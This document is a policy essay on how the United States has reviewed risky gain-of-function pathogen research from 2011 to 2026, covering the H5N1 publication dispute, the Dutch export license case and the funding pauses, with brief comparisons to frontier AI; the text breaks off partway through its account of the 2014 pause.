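# Reviewing risky research before it happens: what the gain-of-function controversies show, and what carries over to frontier AI

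## What gain-of-function research is and where review can take place

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. Most of it raises no special safety question. Since 2011, though, scientists and officials in the United States have argued over a small part of it, in which researchers alter a pathogen (an organism that causes disease) in ways that could make it more dangerous to people. Supporters hope to learn how pathogens might evolve, so that vaccines and surveillance can be ready. Opponents fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could misuse it or the published results.

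Much of the argument is about who should review a risky experiment, when, and with what power to stop it. The US government has tried review at publication, halts to funding, review before funding is awarded, and committees inside universities. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, face a similar decision when they train or release a system that could help someone do serious harm.

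### The broad category and the disputed part

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, applies the term "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that confers a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations occur naturally all the time. Influenza viruses change as they copy themselves, which is one reason people catch flu more than once. In 1997, a natural mutation in a strain of H5N1 bird flu led to a deadly outbreak in Hong Kong, where the virus passed directly from poultry to people. Researchers induce changes in the laboratory because they want to understand such events before they happen.

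The phrase "gain-of-function" entered public debate in 2011, when critics applied it to two H5N1 projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had funded. The phrase was too broad for their concern because it also covers a great deal of harmless biology. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee with only advisory powers, proposed the narrower term "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could generate a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent (able to cause severe disease) in humans.

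Even with the narrower label, people define the research differently. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a broad definition that covers any research that adds, removes or enhances a trait in a microorganism and could thereby raise the risk of human illness or death. GAO counted experiments on Ebola vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, although those experiments did not make Ebola more likely to pass to people. NSABB's wording would probably exclude such work. The Congressional Research Service warned that a rule with a broad definition can cover research that nobody is worried about, that a rule with a narrow one may have little effect, and that researchers or agencies can interpret either definition in a way that lets a project continue.

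### DURC, potential pandemic pathogens and ePPPs

Official reviews have mostly used terms other than "gain-of-function." GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) sets out the terms that governed federal review for most of the period.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research that is likely to yield knowledge, products or technologies a hostile person could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

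A potential pandemic pathogen is one that probably both spreads easily and uncontrollably among people and causes serious disease or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is one that results from enhancing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The definition excludes pathogens that circulate in nature or that scientists have recovered from nature, however dangerous they are. Under the 2017 P3CO framework, the health department's special review of ePPP proposals also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and activities connected with making vaccines.

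DURC and ePPP overlap, but neither category contains the other. A project on a toxin can be DURC, but it can never involve an ePPP because toxins do not spread from person to person. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 applied only to listed agents, so a virus missing from the list could become an ePPP in the laboratory without triggering a DURC review. Research on bird flu can fall into both categories. By September 2022 the health department had reviewed three ePPP proposals, and GAO found that two of them, both on highly pathogenic avian influenza, fell under the P3CO framework, the DURC policies and the federal rules on especially hazardous agents.

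The vocabulary changed again in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC and P3CO policies and introduced the category of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal agencies may not fund. Research is DGOF if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Work that could potentially do so is "potential DGOF" and needs outside review before an agency can fund it.

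### One proposal and the people who could stop it

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH to fund a project on a highly pathogenic bird flu virus, and one of her experiments might make the virus better at spreading between mammals. At present, the project would be on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees, kept all potential DGOF work on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the hold in place in late November. Below is the route her proposal would take once the new rules are in operation, along with the older rules that would still apply.

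She is the first reviewer of her own experiment. Before she writes anything down, nobody else knows it exists, and she can drop it or choose a safer method without asking permission. A federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, helps her match precautions to hazards on a scale of four biosafety levels, but the manual is advice unless a funder makes it a condition. The July 2026 policy, however, requires her to decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to her answer in writing before she applies. If her answer is deliberately false, she can lose federal funding for up to five years. An honest scientist may still misjudge her own experiment and send it down the ordinary track. The policy also requires funding agencies to search for cases that applicants missed, and it allows the new review panel to audit up to 25% of negative attestations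 each year.

The next place for review is the university, where an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approves and oversees work with certain biological materials. The IBC must approve the containment and safety practices before research of this kind begins. IBCs exist because of the *NIH Guidelines*, a set of safety rules for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH (2026) describes the *Guidelines*, which are not law, as a term and condition of award. Under them, an institution must register its committee with the agency. Once a university takes NIH money for research with such material, the *Guidelines* apply across the institution, including to projects that NIH does not fund. Many universities also choose to give their IBCs wider duties than NIH requires.

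The July 2026 policy adds a separate committee, the institutional review entity, with at least five members who know the life sciences well enough to judge potential DGOF work. The review entity must consider how the experiment could affect society if it succeeded or went wrong, while the IBC focuses mainly on safe handling. The review entity does an initial risk-benefit analysis with the virologist and sends its findings to NIH, and a designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. Both the committee and the official again get their authority from conditions on federal money.

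At NIH, peer reviewers first judge the proposal's scientific merit and flag biological hazards. If they recommend it, NIH staff go through a safety checklist. The funding agency then decides whether the proposal must go to a higher review, a step called referral. Under the P3CO framework, the higher reviewer was a group inside the health department. Under the July 2026 policy, it is the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single government panel that should report within 90 days where practicable. Both were designed to make recommendations and leave the final decision to the funding agency, though the agency may not fund work that meets the DGOF definition.

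At this point NIH, like any funder, can refuse to pay for the experiment or attach conditions to the money, but a refusal does not make the experiment illegal. The virologist could still look for money in the private sector, which carries out a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that the Congressional Research Service cites.

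If the grant is awarded, oversight continues in the laboratory. The virologist sends NIH progress reports at least once a year, and NIH can use them to add safety terms to later awards. The university's review entity checks annually that she is following her risk mitigation plan. If the work looks as if it may be DGOF, she has to halt it immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. For accidents, the *Guidelines*, as NIH summarizes them, give an institution thirty days to report significant problems, but require immediate notice of exposures at the two highest biosafety levels. These requirements are all grant conditions too. A federal statute applies only because the virus she has chosen is on the government's list of especially hazardous agents.

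A journal editor is the last person who could intervene, but the government can only advise editors. NSABB can recommend that a journal hold back details, as it did over the H5N1 papers in 2011. Under the July 2026 policy, editors "could consider" a stricter review for potential DGOF manuscripts. An author's funder can impose binding duties by writing them into the risk mitigation plan, including a duty to warn the publisher before submitting a paper. By this stage, the organism already exists and the research team knows how they made it.

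### The Federal Select Agent Program

Most of the review steps above would no longer apply if the virologist and her university gave up federal money. The main one that would still apply is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. Under statutes passed in 2002, the health department lists agents that could severely threaten public health, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program together.

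Anyone who wants to work with a listed agent must register, and so must the facility. In 2023 the register held 8,599 people and 226 entities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each entity must write biosafety, security and incident response plans, which federal inspectors review. The health department's inspector general can investigate violations and impose civil fines. These rules apply regardless of who funds the research.

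The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, though the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) called the program a "partial exception." The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* confirms that the position was the same after the July 2026 policy.

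The exception is partial because the program works from a list. CDC decides what to include by weighing an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. These decisions can separate strains of the same virus. The Congo Basin strain of mpox was listed, but the milder West African strain behind the 2022 outbreak was not. A list also works poorly for new agents. Health officials told GAO that adding SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would have subjected hospitals and diagnostic laboratories to inspections and paperwork during an emergency, and the statute lets the department waive those duties for at most 60 days. The department did add certain laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus in November 2021.

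The program's rules also cover only who holds an agent, where, and how securely. The dispute is over whether the knowledge from an experiment is worth the danger. That judgment is left to the funder, which loses its leverage when the grant ends.

### GAO's five elements of effective oversight

To judge whether a system like this works, it helps to have a standard that did not come from either side of the gain-of-function dispute. GAO has one. Its auditors developed five elements of effective oversight for fields in which accidents are unlikely but their effects reach far, and they have applied them to nuclear safety, oil and gas management and high-containment laboratories. In GAO's wording, slightly condensed, they are:

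- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer can carry out reviews and has the working knowledge to check compliance.
- Transparency: the overseer gives key information to the people whom the operations most affect.
- Technical expertise: the overseer has enough staff with the skill to make sound safety and security assessments.
- Independence: the overseer is structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees.
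- Enforcement authority: the overseer has clear and sufficient power to require compliance.

The bird flu proposal shows how unevenly expertise, independence and enforcement power can be spread among reviewers. A university committee may know the laboratory well, but it belongs to the institution that wants the grant. NIH has expertise and can withhold money, but it also funds the research it oversees. The Federal Select Agent Program can enforce its rules with legal penalties, though only for a limited list of pathogens and toxins. A journal editor is independent of the funder but may have nobody on staff who can assess a security risk.

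Two of the elements can also conflict with other goals. Publishing the details of a review makes it easier to trust, but the Congressional Research Service points out that disclosure could reveal methods that reviewers had judged dangerous. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Independent reviewers may also lack expertise, since the people who best understand an unusual pathogen are often the ones who work on it.

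GAO's list describes a well-designed overseer but doesn't measure whether the overseer makes good decisions. A panel could satisfy all five elements and still approve a bad experiment or delay useful ones for months.

### Main events, 2011 to 2026

- 2011–2012: Two H5N1 bird flu studies start a dispute over publication and accidental release.
- 2012: The US government issues a policy for federal oversight of DURC.
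- June–July 2014: Federal laboratories mishandle live anthrax bacteria and discover forgotten vials of smallpox virus.
- 2014: A companion policy gives research institutions their own DURC duties.
- October 2014: The White House pauses funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- May 2016: NSABB recommends extra review for a small subset of gain-of-function research.
- January 2017: The White House science office publishes guidance for reviewing ePPP research before funding.
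- December 2017: The health department adopts the P3CO framework.
- 2020: The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains unresolved, renews attention to pathogen research.
- February 2022: NIH asks NSABB to re-examine the P3CO and DURC policies.
- January 2023: GAO finds that the P3CO framework does not fully meet its five elements.
- May 2024: The White House issues a single policy to replace the DURC and P3CO rules from May 2025.
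- May 5, 2025: Executive Order 14292 orders a replacement for the 2024 policy and a halt to dangerous gain-of-function funding.
- May 7, 2025: NIH stops accepting applications for such research.
- June 2025: NIH suspends funding for existing projects and begins to post the rosters of biosafety committees.
- January 2026: GAO reports that the health department has not carried out its 2023 recommendations.
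- July 20, 2026: The new federal policy bars funding for DGOF research and provides for the ITPRB.
- August 19, 2026: NIH proposes, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a biosafety policy covering all biohazards.
- October 19, 2026: Public comment on the draft biosafety policy closes.

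## Review at publication: the H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In the fall of 2011, two research groups with NIH funding sent papers on H5N1 bird flu to leading scientific journals. Each group had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* noted in March 2013 that both men had chosen a publisher outside the country where they did the work. Because of that choice, export law would become an issue for Fouchier.

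The US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts before publication. The board had reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus in 2005 and advised open publication. This time it advised the journals to omit some of the content.

### The advice to remove the details

The board thought the finding was important. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and that the experiments confirmed it could. But the board also thought the full papers would enable others to make such a virus. As a compromise, it proposed publishing the general conclusions without the methods and data needed to repeat the work.

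The health department accepted this advice and passed it to the authors and editors, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (December 20, 2011). The board also wanted the authors to say more about the purpose of the research and the safety precautions they had taken. The government said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who track flu outbreaks.

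The editors would consider cutting the papers only if flu researchers and surveillance teams could still get the full results, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The board had recommended these cuts before anyone had built a system for sharing the full results with those groups.

The journals were also free to ignore the advice, though both chose to wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, the health department had tried once before, on security grounds, to discourage a journal from publishing a paper, and that journal published it anyway.

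### A moratorium and a meeting in Geneva

Removing text from a paper does not stop a virus from escaping from a laboratory. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers, 36 by the NSABB's count, announced that they would stop certain experiments for 60 days. According to NIH (2012), the moratorium covered research that makes highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and any work with H5N1 viruses that could already spread between ferrets. NIH, the CDC and other US agencies said they would abide by it too. The researchers extended the moratorium several weeks later and ended it in January 2013.

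The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 experts to Geneva on February 16 and 17. They concluded that H5N1 research should continue, but that the moratorium should last until a review of the safety and security conditions for such work was complete. They saw no added value in publishing redacted papers and thought full publication would be better for public health. They made publication conditional on a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of the safety and security questions that the new knowledge raised. They also accepted that a system for sharing sensitive results with a select group might be useful in future.

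The group was not well placed to judge the security risks. It included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had paid for their studies, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). In March, the Dutch government told its parliament that no security or non-proliferation experts had attended, in one of the letters filed as Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) ("bird flu crisis"; the Tweede Kamer is the lower house). The ministers wanted the proliferation risk assessed separately before anyone published. Gerbrands, a member of the lower house, was harsher in a Tweede Kamer debate the next day. She had little confidence in a panel so full of virologists and said that scientists could not be left to estimate the risks of their own field.

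The meeting changed the course of the American review. The authors presented data there that they had not made public, and NIH asked them to revise their manuscripts and resubmit them to the NSABB. The health department stood by the December advice until the board had met again.

### Why the board reversed itself

The NSABB met in closed session on March 29 and 30, 2012. Its members read the revised papers, questioned both authors, and heard from flu experts, journal editors and public health officials. National security officials gave them a classified briefing. The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's.

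In its public statement, the NSABB (2012) said that new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation." The longer *Findings* explain that the board started from a presumption in favor of openness. It would support restrictions only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or if the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it.

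On the risk, the majority decided that the revised papers were not "immediately enabling". In their reading, neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They gave considerable weight to the clarification that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, promised that the published paper would make this clear.

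The majority also saw larger benefits than the board had seen in the fall. Unpublished findings about how H5N1 was changing in the wild suggested that the laboratory results could help surveillance teams and might help governments choose vaccine strains and plan stockpiles. Members also worried that countries with H5N1 outbreaks might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be withholding health information.

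The Congressional Research Service observed that the board did not rank these reasons. Outsiders could not check some of the evidence, because the field data were unpublished and the security briefing was secret.

The board probably had another reason that it did not list. When members asked during the meeting about the system for sharing the withheld details, officials said they were still looking for one. The board later described its choices as "binary", either publishing openly or restricting severely, for example by classifying the work. A member who had favored redaction in December thus had to choose in March between releasing the whole paper and keeping it from the scientists who could use it. The six dissenters voted against communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper at all, rather than for a shortened version.

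Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the research, also saw the reversal as a practical decision. He argued that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak, saying that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified" (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

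Although the board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publication, it asked Fouchier for several scientific clarifications and advised him to leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible between mammals through the air. So the board still believed that some results should not be published, and it considered Fouchier's manuscript only narrowly acceptable.

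The health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the new advice in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in early May. Fouchier still needed the Dutch government's permission to publish his.

### The dissenters' case

The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper disagreed with the majority about its contents. They thought it described viruses that spread through the air and also appeared to be as pathogenic as Fouchier's starting strain, so they considered the data "immediately and directly enabling." They found Kawaoka's data less directly usable and joined the vote to publish his paper.

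They were also skeptical about the benefits. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, and surveillance teams that concentrated on the published changes could miss more important ones. Surveillance in 2012 was in any case too weak to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. The dissenters did not deny that the research might prove useful one day, but they doubted that health officials could use it in the near term and thought that someone could misuse it in that time.

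The majority's case for surveillance rested mostly on possible benefits. It said the data "may benefit" public health and conceded that more research would have to confirm this. But the dissenters could not show that anyone was likely to attempt an attack, or could carry one out using the paper. The Congressional Research Service judged that even with the published methods, a person would need additional technical knowledge and skill. The board conceded in its later draft report that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments."

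### Was the second meeting balanced?

One of the six, Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, thought the meeting had been slanted. In a letter of April 12 to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, he wrote that the agenda and the list of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred." He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in carefully weighing risk and benefit, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

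The letter leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) set out Osterholm's complaints. His center publishes CIDRAP News, which also reported NIH's answer at length. He objected that the experts who told the board how hard it would be to copy the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's advice would affect their own work. He also objected that nobody from front-line H5N1 control spoke about whether the data would help, although specialists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that it would change little without major new resources. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard and said it ignored the danger that careless scientists, rather than terrorists, would repeat the work in poorly equipped laboratories.

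Patterson rejected the charge in a letter of April 25, which CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarized. She wrote that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and had found no comments on it from Osterholm, nor any suggestions of other experts to invite. Surveillance and control, she said, had been covered by an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official. She added that board members were themselves experts whom the government had chosen for impartial advice, and that they had debated at length whether the papers would help an attacker. Many had told her they found the security briefing "thorough and helpful."

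Her answers on procedure are strong. If Osterholm saw the agenda a week in advance and said nothing, his complaint loses some force. Her answer on conflicts of interest is weaker. The board's own expertise did not make its outside witnesses disinterested, and NIH, which arranged the meeting, had funded both studies. In terms of GAO's five elements, the board had expertise, but it relied on an agency with a stake in the result for its agenda and evidence. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said that Osterholm had made "very valid points". None of this proves that different speakers would have changed any of the twelve votes.

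### Why nobody could carry out the redaction

Deciding who could read the material cut from the papers was harder than deciding what to cut. The government never found a workable answer, and the health department eventually rejected controlled access as infeasible for these two manuscripts.

Some of the difficulties were practical. An official would have had to decide which scientists had a legitimate need for the details, including scientists who entered the field years later. Some organization would have had to store the details, control access to them, and penalize readers who passed them on, perhaps by building on them in their own papers. Journals were poorly equipped for this job, since they exist to distribute research. The information had also begun to spread before the board gave its advice, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta months earlier, in September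 2011.

American law offered few options between open publication and classification. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, a long-standing presidential directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should be freely available, and if the government must restrict them, it should do so by classifying them. But classified flu data would have been useless to most of the health officials it was meant to help.

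Export control could have made a middle course even harder. The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical information about listed pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. Fundamental research is exempt, but only if the scientists can publish freely. According to the Congressional Research Service, research no longer counts as fundamental if a funding agency requires a security review before publication, and export rules can then apply to it. They can apply even inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national there as an export. A university laboratory with foreign students might therefore need licenses for its own staff. An agency that tried to restrict one paper could end up imposing export controls on the whole project behind it.

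Restricting access to the results also posed an international problem. Under a WHO agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries provide flu virus samples and in return share in the benefits of the research. The two studies had used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia. If the United States decided which foreign scientists could see the results, countries that supplied samples might reasonably have questioned whether to send more. For this reason, the experts in Geneva thought that restrictions would probably damage pandemic preparedness.

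Editors at the two journals drew different conclusions from the episode. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favored full publication, and its editors announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving sensitive results to people who needed them. Because *Nature* was unwilling to take part, even a well-designed system would have covered only some of the papers.

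None of these obstacles makes controlled access impossible. The federal government already vets the people who handle select agents, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that it could adapt such a system to information if it spent enough money. The NSABB went on asking for one. In November 2012 it proposed four signs that an H5N1 result might need restricted communication:

- The work produces a strain with greater transmissibility, pathogenicity or a similar trait, which could do substantial harm.
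- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, treatments or other defenses are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the information with little further knowledge and with readily available skills and materials.

The board thought that a single sign could be decisive if the danger was severe enough. It said that designing an access system was "beyond the scope" of its report. A year after its first advice, the board could describe more clearly what to withhold, but it still could not say how to share the withheld material. AI companies face the same problem when they withhold findings about dangerous capabilities.

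### The Dutch export license

The Netherlands, unlike the United States, could make it a crime to publish without permission. The Dutch government had not planned to use export law in this way. According to a presentation in *Gain of Function Debate* (2021), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Dutch officials learned of the dispute from the American debate and looked for a way to intervene, and an export license was the only one they could find.

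European Union rules require a license to export certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, or detailed information about how to make them. *Science* is an American journal, so the Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed a license to send it his manuscript. He had also needed a license, with strict conditions, to discuss the details with the small group in Geneva. If he had published without a license, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

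Fouchier applied for the license under protest. On April 23, 2012, the Dutch government brought together thirty experts, this time including specialists in security and non-proliferation, along with representatives of Vietnam and Indonesia. The group was more varied than the one in Geneva, but the ministers later told the Tweede Kamer that they had not asked it for a recommendation. The government, whose decision was binding, granted the license four days later. In a short letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker, the state secretary responsible, said he had taken into account the favorable advice of the NSABB, an American committee with no binding power, and the American government's decision to accept that advice.

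*Science* published the paper in June 2012, but Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the principle. It relied on two exceptions in the European rules, for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he was trying to understand how H5N1 becomes transmissible, which is a basic question, and that his methods were well known.

The district court ruled for the government in September 2013. CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) that the judges considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal" and so beyond basic research. They read the exceptions narrowly and held that scientists do not have the right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

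In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether it was correct. The appeal court held that Erasmus had nothing to sue over because Fouchier had received his license, and that the lower court should never have taken the case. The case left unsettled whether a government may require an export license for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist who had followed the dispute closely, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the requirement still stood. To challenge it, a scientist would have to go to court before applying for a license or after being refused one.

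Export control worked in the narrow sense that Fouchier obeyed it, but it was a strange way to review research. It applies only to listed pathogens, and Fouchier noted that H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China in 2013, was not on the list. It also depends on where the publisher is. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no license, even though readers around the world could download it within minutes.

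The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences instead proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The Dutch government declined in October 2014 because it believed its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. According to van der Bruggen, the academy thought that misuse of research involves more than exports and that neither office was independent of the government.

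### Is publication too late?

The NSABB drew this lesson itself in March 2012, writing that researchers and agencies should identify such problems early, not after the work is done, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication." The board was plainly right about accidents, since the most it could do by then to prevent them was avoid encouraging more laboratories to work with the altered viruses. According to Butler and Ledford, the worry that more laboratories would do so had contributed to the board's December advice.

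Fouchier's project had already gone through a good deal of review, which the Dutch health minister described to the lower house of parliament in February 2012. Fouchier's department and the medical center's biosafety officer had discussed the work in advance. NIH and the US health department had assessed the proposal with help from outside experts. The Dutch environment ministry had issued a permit after consulting a scientific commission on genetic modification, and CDC inspectors had visited the laboratory in February 2011.

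The minister added that the permit decision had concerned only safety, not whether the research was desirable or whether anyone should publish its results. In the March debate another member of parliament, Ormel, complained that nobody had asked the central question of whether to do such research at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not recognize the security implications of the results until the authors had submitted their manuscripts. An earlier review would not have been enough by itself, because the early reviewers had looked mainly at whether the team could do the work safely. Someone also needed to ask what would happen if the work succeeded.

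The Dutch academy had issued a biosecurity code of conduct in 2007, and Fouchier had served on its advisory board. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier used the code when he planned the H5N1 project and believed that his work complied with it. Van der Bruggen said the code was meant to make people think about misuse. They could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

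Even with better questions, early review can't catch every risk, because research produces surprises. Van der Bruggen said that Fouchier's team was surprised when the virus became transmissible through the air. In a starker case from 2001, scientists working on fertility for pest control accidentally found a change to mousepox that made vaccination in mice ineffective. Other people feared that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine, a risk that a reviewer would not have seen in the original proposal.

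A review at publication can catch such surprises, since the reviewers have results instead of predictions. It also comes just before the information spreads, when a decision to withhold could still matter. Its weakness in 2012 was that the reviewers had few useful options. I think the NSABB reached a more defensible conclusion in November, that projects need review when scientists conceive them, while they carry them out, and when they communicate the results.

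The publication review delayed the papers by several months. It also led the authors to explain the public health value of their work more fully and to correct a misunderstanding about how deadly Fouchier's virus was. The controversy led researchers to stop a line of experiments for a year, though no government had ordered them to, and hastened a federal policy that moved part of the review to an earlier stage.

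### The DURC policy of March 29, 2012

The White House issued the policy on the day the NSABB began its second review. It required every federal agency that funds life-science research to check its current and proposed projects for dual-use research of concern. Agencies had not done this systematically before. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven types of experiment.

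If an agency found such a project, it had to assess the risks and work with the researcher or institution on a plan to reduce them. The plan could change the design of the experiment, require regular progress reviews, or settle in advance how the scientists would communicate their results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could classify the research, end its funding, or ask for redaction, which remained voluntary. Agencies had 90 days to report what they found to the president's homeland security adviser, and then had to report twice a year.

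NIH's first search found 785 projects that used a listed agent, 381 at outside institutions and 404 in its own laboratories. NIH designated ten as DURC, all at outside institutions. Seven involved influenza, and the others involved the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. NIH and the researchers then agreed on measures to reduce the risk in each case. Because NIH designated so few projects, the policy seems not to have burdened much research. But NIH was searching its own portfolio, so we can't tell from the count whether it found every project it should have.

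Ebright, who had criticized NIH for funding the H5N1 work, called the new rules "a tremendous step forward" because they made early review compulsory. But he objected that agencies would report to their own parent departments, with no independent check on their decisions. The Congressional Research Service said the policy would probably have missed the mousepox discovery, because mousepox was not on the list. It also noted that the policy applied only to federally sponsored research, and that the government paid for about 53% of basic research and 39% of applied research in the United States. The service added that a program manager who mostly cleared harmless projects might come to expect the next one to be harmless.

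The policy gave agencies a way to manage risky projects but little help deciding which ones should not go ahead. The NSABB had asked for guidance on that point in March 2012, especially for experiments that change how an animal virus spreads or which species it can infect. The health department responded with a separate framework for funding decisions, which at first covered only proposals that might make H5N1 transmissible through the air between mammals. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for a wider group of experiments while officials considered how to handle them.

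## Stopping work already under way: the pauses of 2014 and 2025

The October 2014 pause applied to a class of experiments, including some that scientists had already begun. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second halt, which was still in place in late November 2026.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents at federal laboratories | Presidential order that cited no particular accident |
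| Scope | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| NIH projects affected | 21 | About 40 |
| Exemptions | 10 | NIH accepts no requests |
| Time allowed for a new policy | Less than a year | 120 days |
| Time taken | 38 months | More than 14 months |

### What set off each halt

In June 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, wrongly believing they had killed them. The mistake may have exposed many workers to a highly virulent strain. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found vials of live smallpox virus in an ordinary cold room instead of a secure repository. GAO treats these two lapses as background to the pause. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017), a Reuters report, also cites safety breaches involving avian flu.

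The anthrax and smallpox lapses were failures of ordinary laboratory practice, not gain-of-function experiments, and the pause that followed covered neither pathogen. In a set of answers for researchers, the U.S. Government (2014) said the accidents had led it to reassess the risks and benefits of a small group of experiments on viruses that could cause a pandemic. This reasoning has some merit, because if the CDC could lose control of anthrax, a university could lose control of an altered flu virus, with much worse results. But the pause could not correct the handling errors that had prompted it, and it stopped work in laboratories that had not made those errors.

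The second halt began on May 5, 2025, when the president signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of paying for life-science research in China and other countries where the United States could not check its safety. He also argued that COVID-19 had revealed the risk of such practices, although the origin of the pandemic remains unresolved.

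The order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. That policy would have combined the DURC and P3CO rules, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that universities had already prepared for it. On May 7, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy and stopped accepting applications for the research the president had called dangerous (*Implementation Update*, 2025).

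### Which experiments had to stop

The U.S. Government (2014) limited the first pause to influenza viruses and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, that can cause severe respiratory disease. It chose these viruses because they all threaten human health and spread through the respiratory route. Agencies would release no new money for a project if they could reasonably expect it to make one of these viruses more pathogenic in mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air.

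Scientists were also told they could continue computer modeling, studies of isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, and most surveillance of natural flu strains, because the definition excluded this work. But the pause applied to every influenza virus, not only the dangerous bird flu strains behind the 2011 dispute.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might include such experiments. It wrote to the lead scientists, asked them to assess whether the pause applied, and then discussed individual experiments with them. GAO gives the final number as 21. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was a small portion of federal research.

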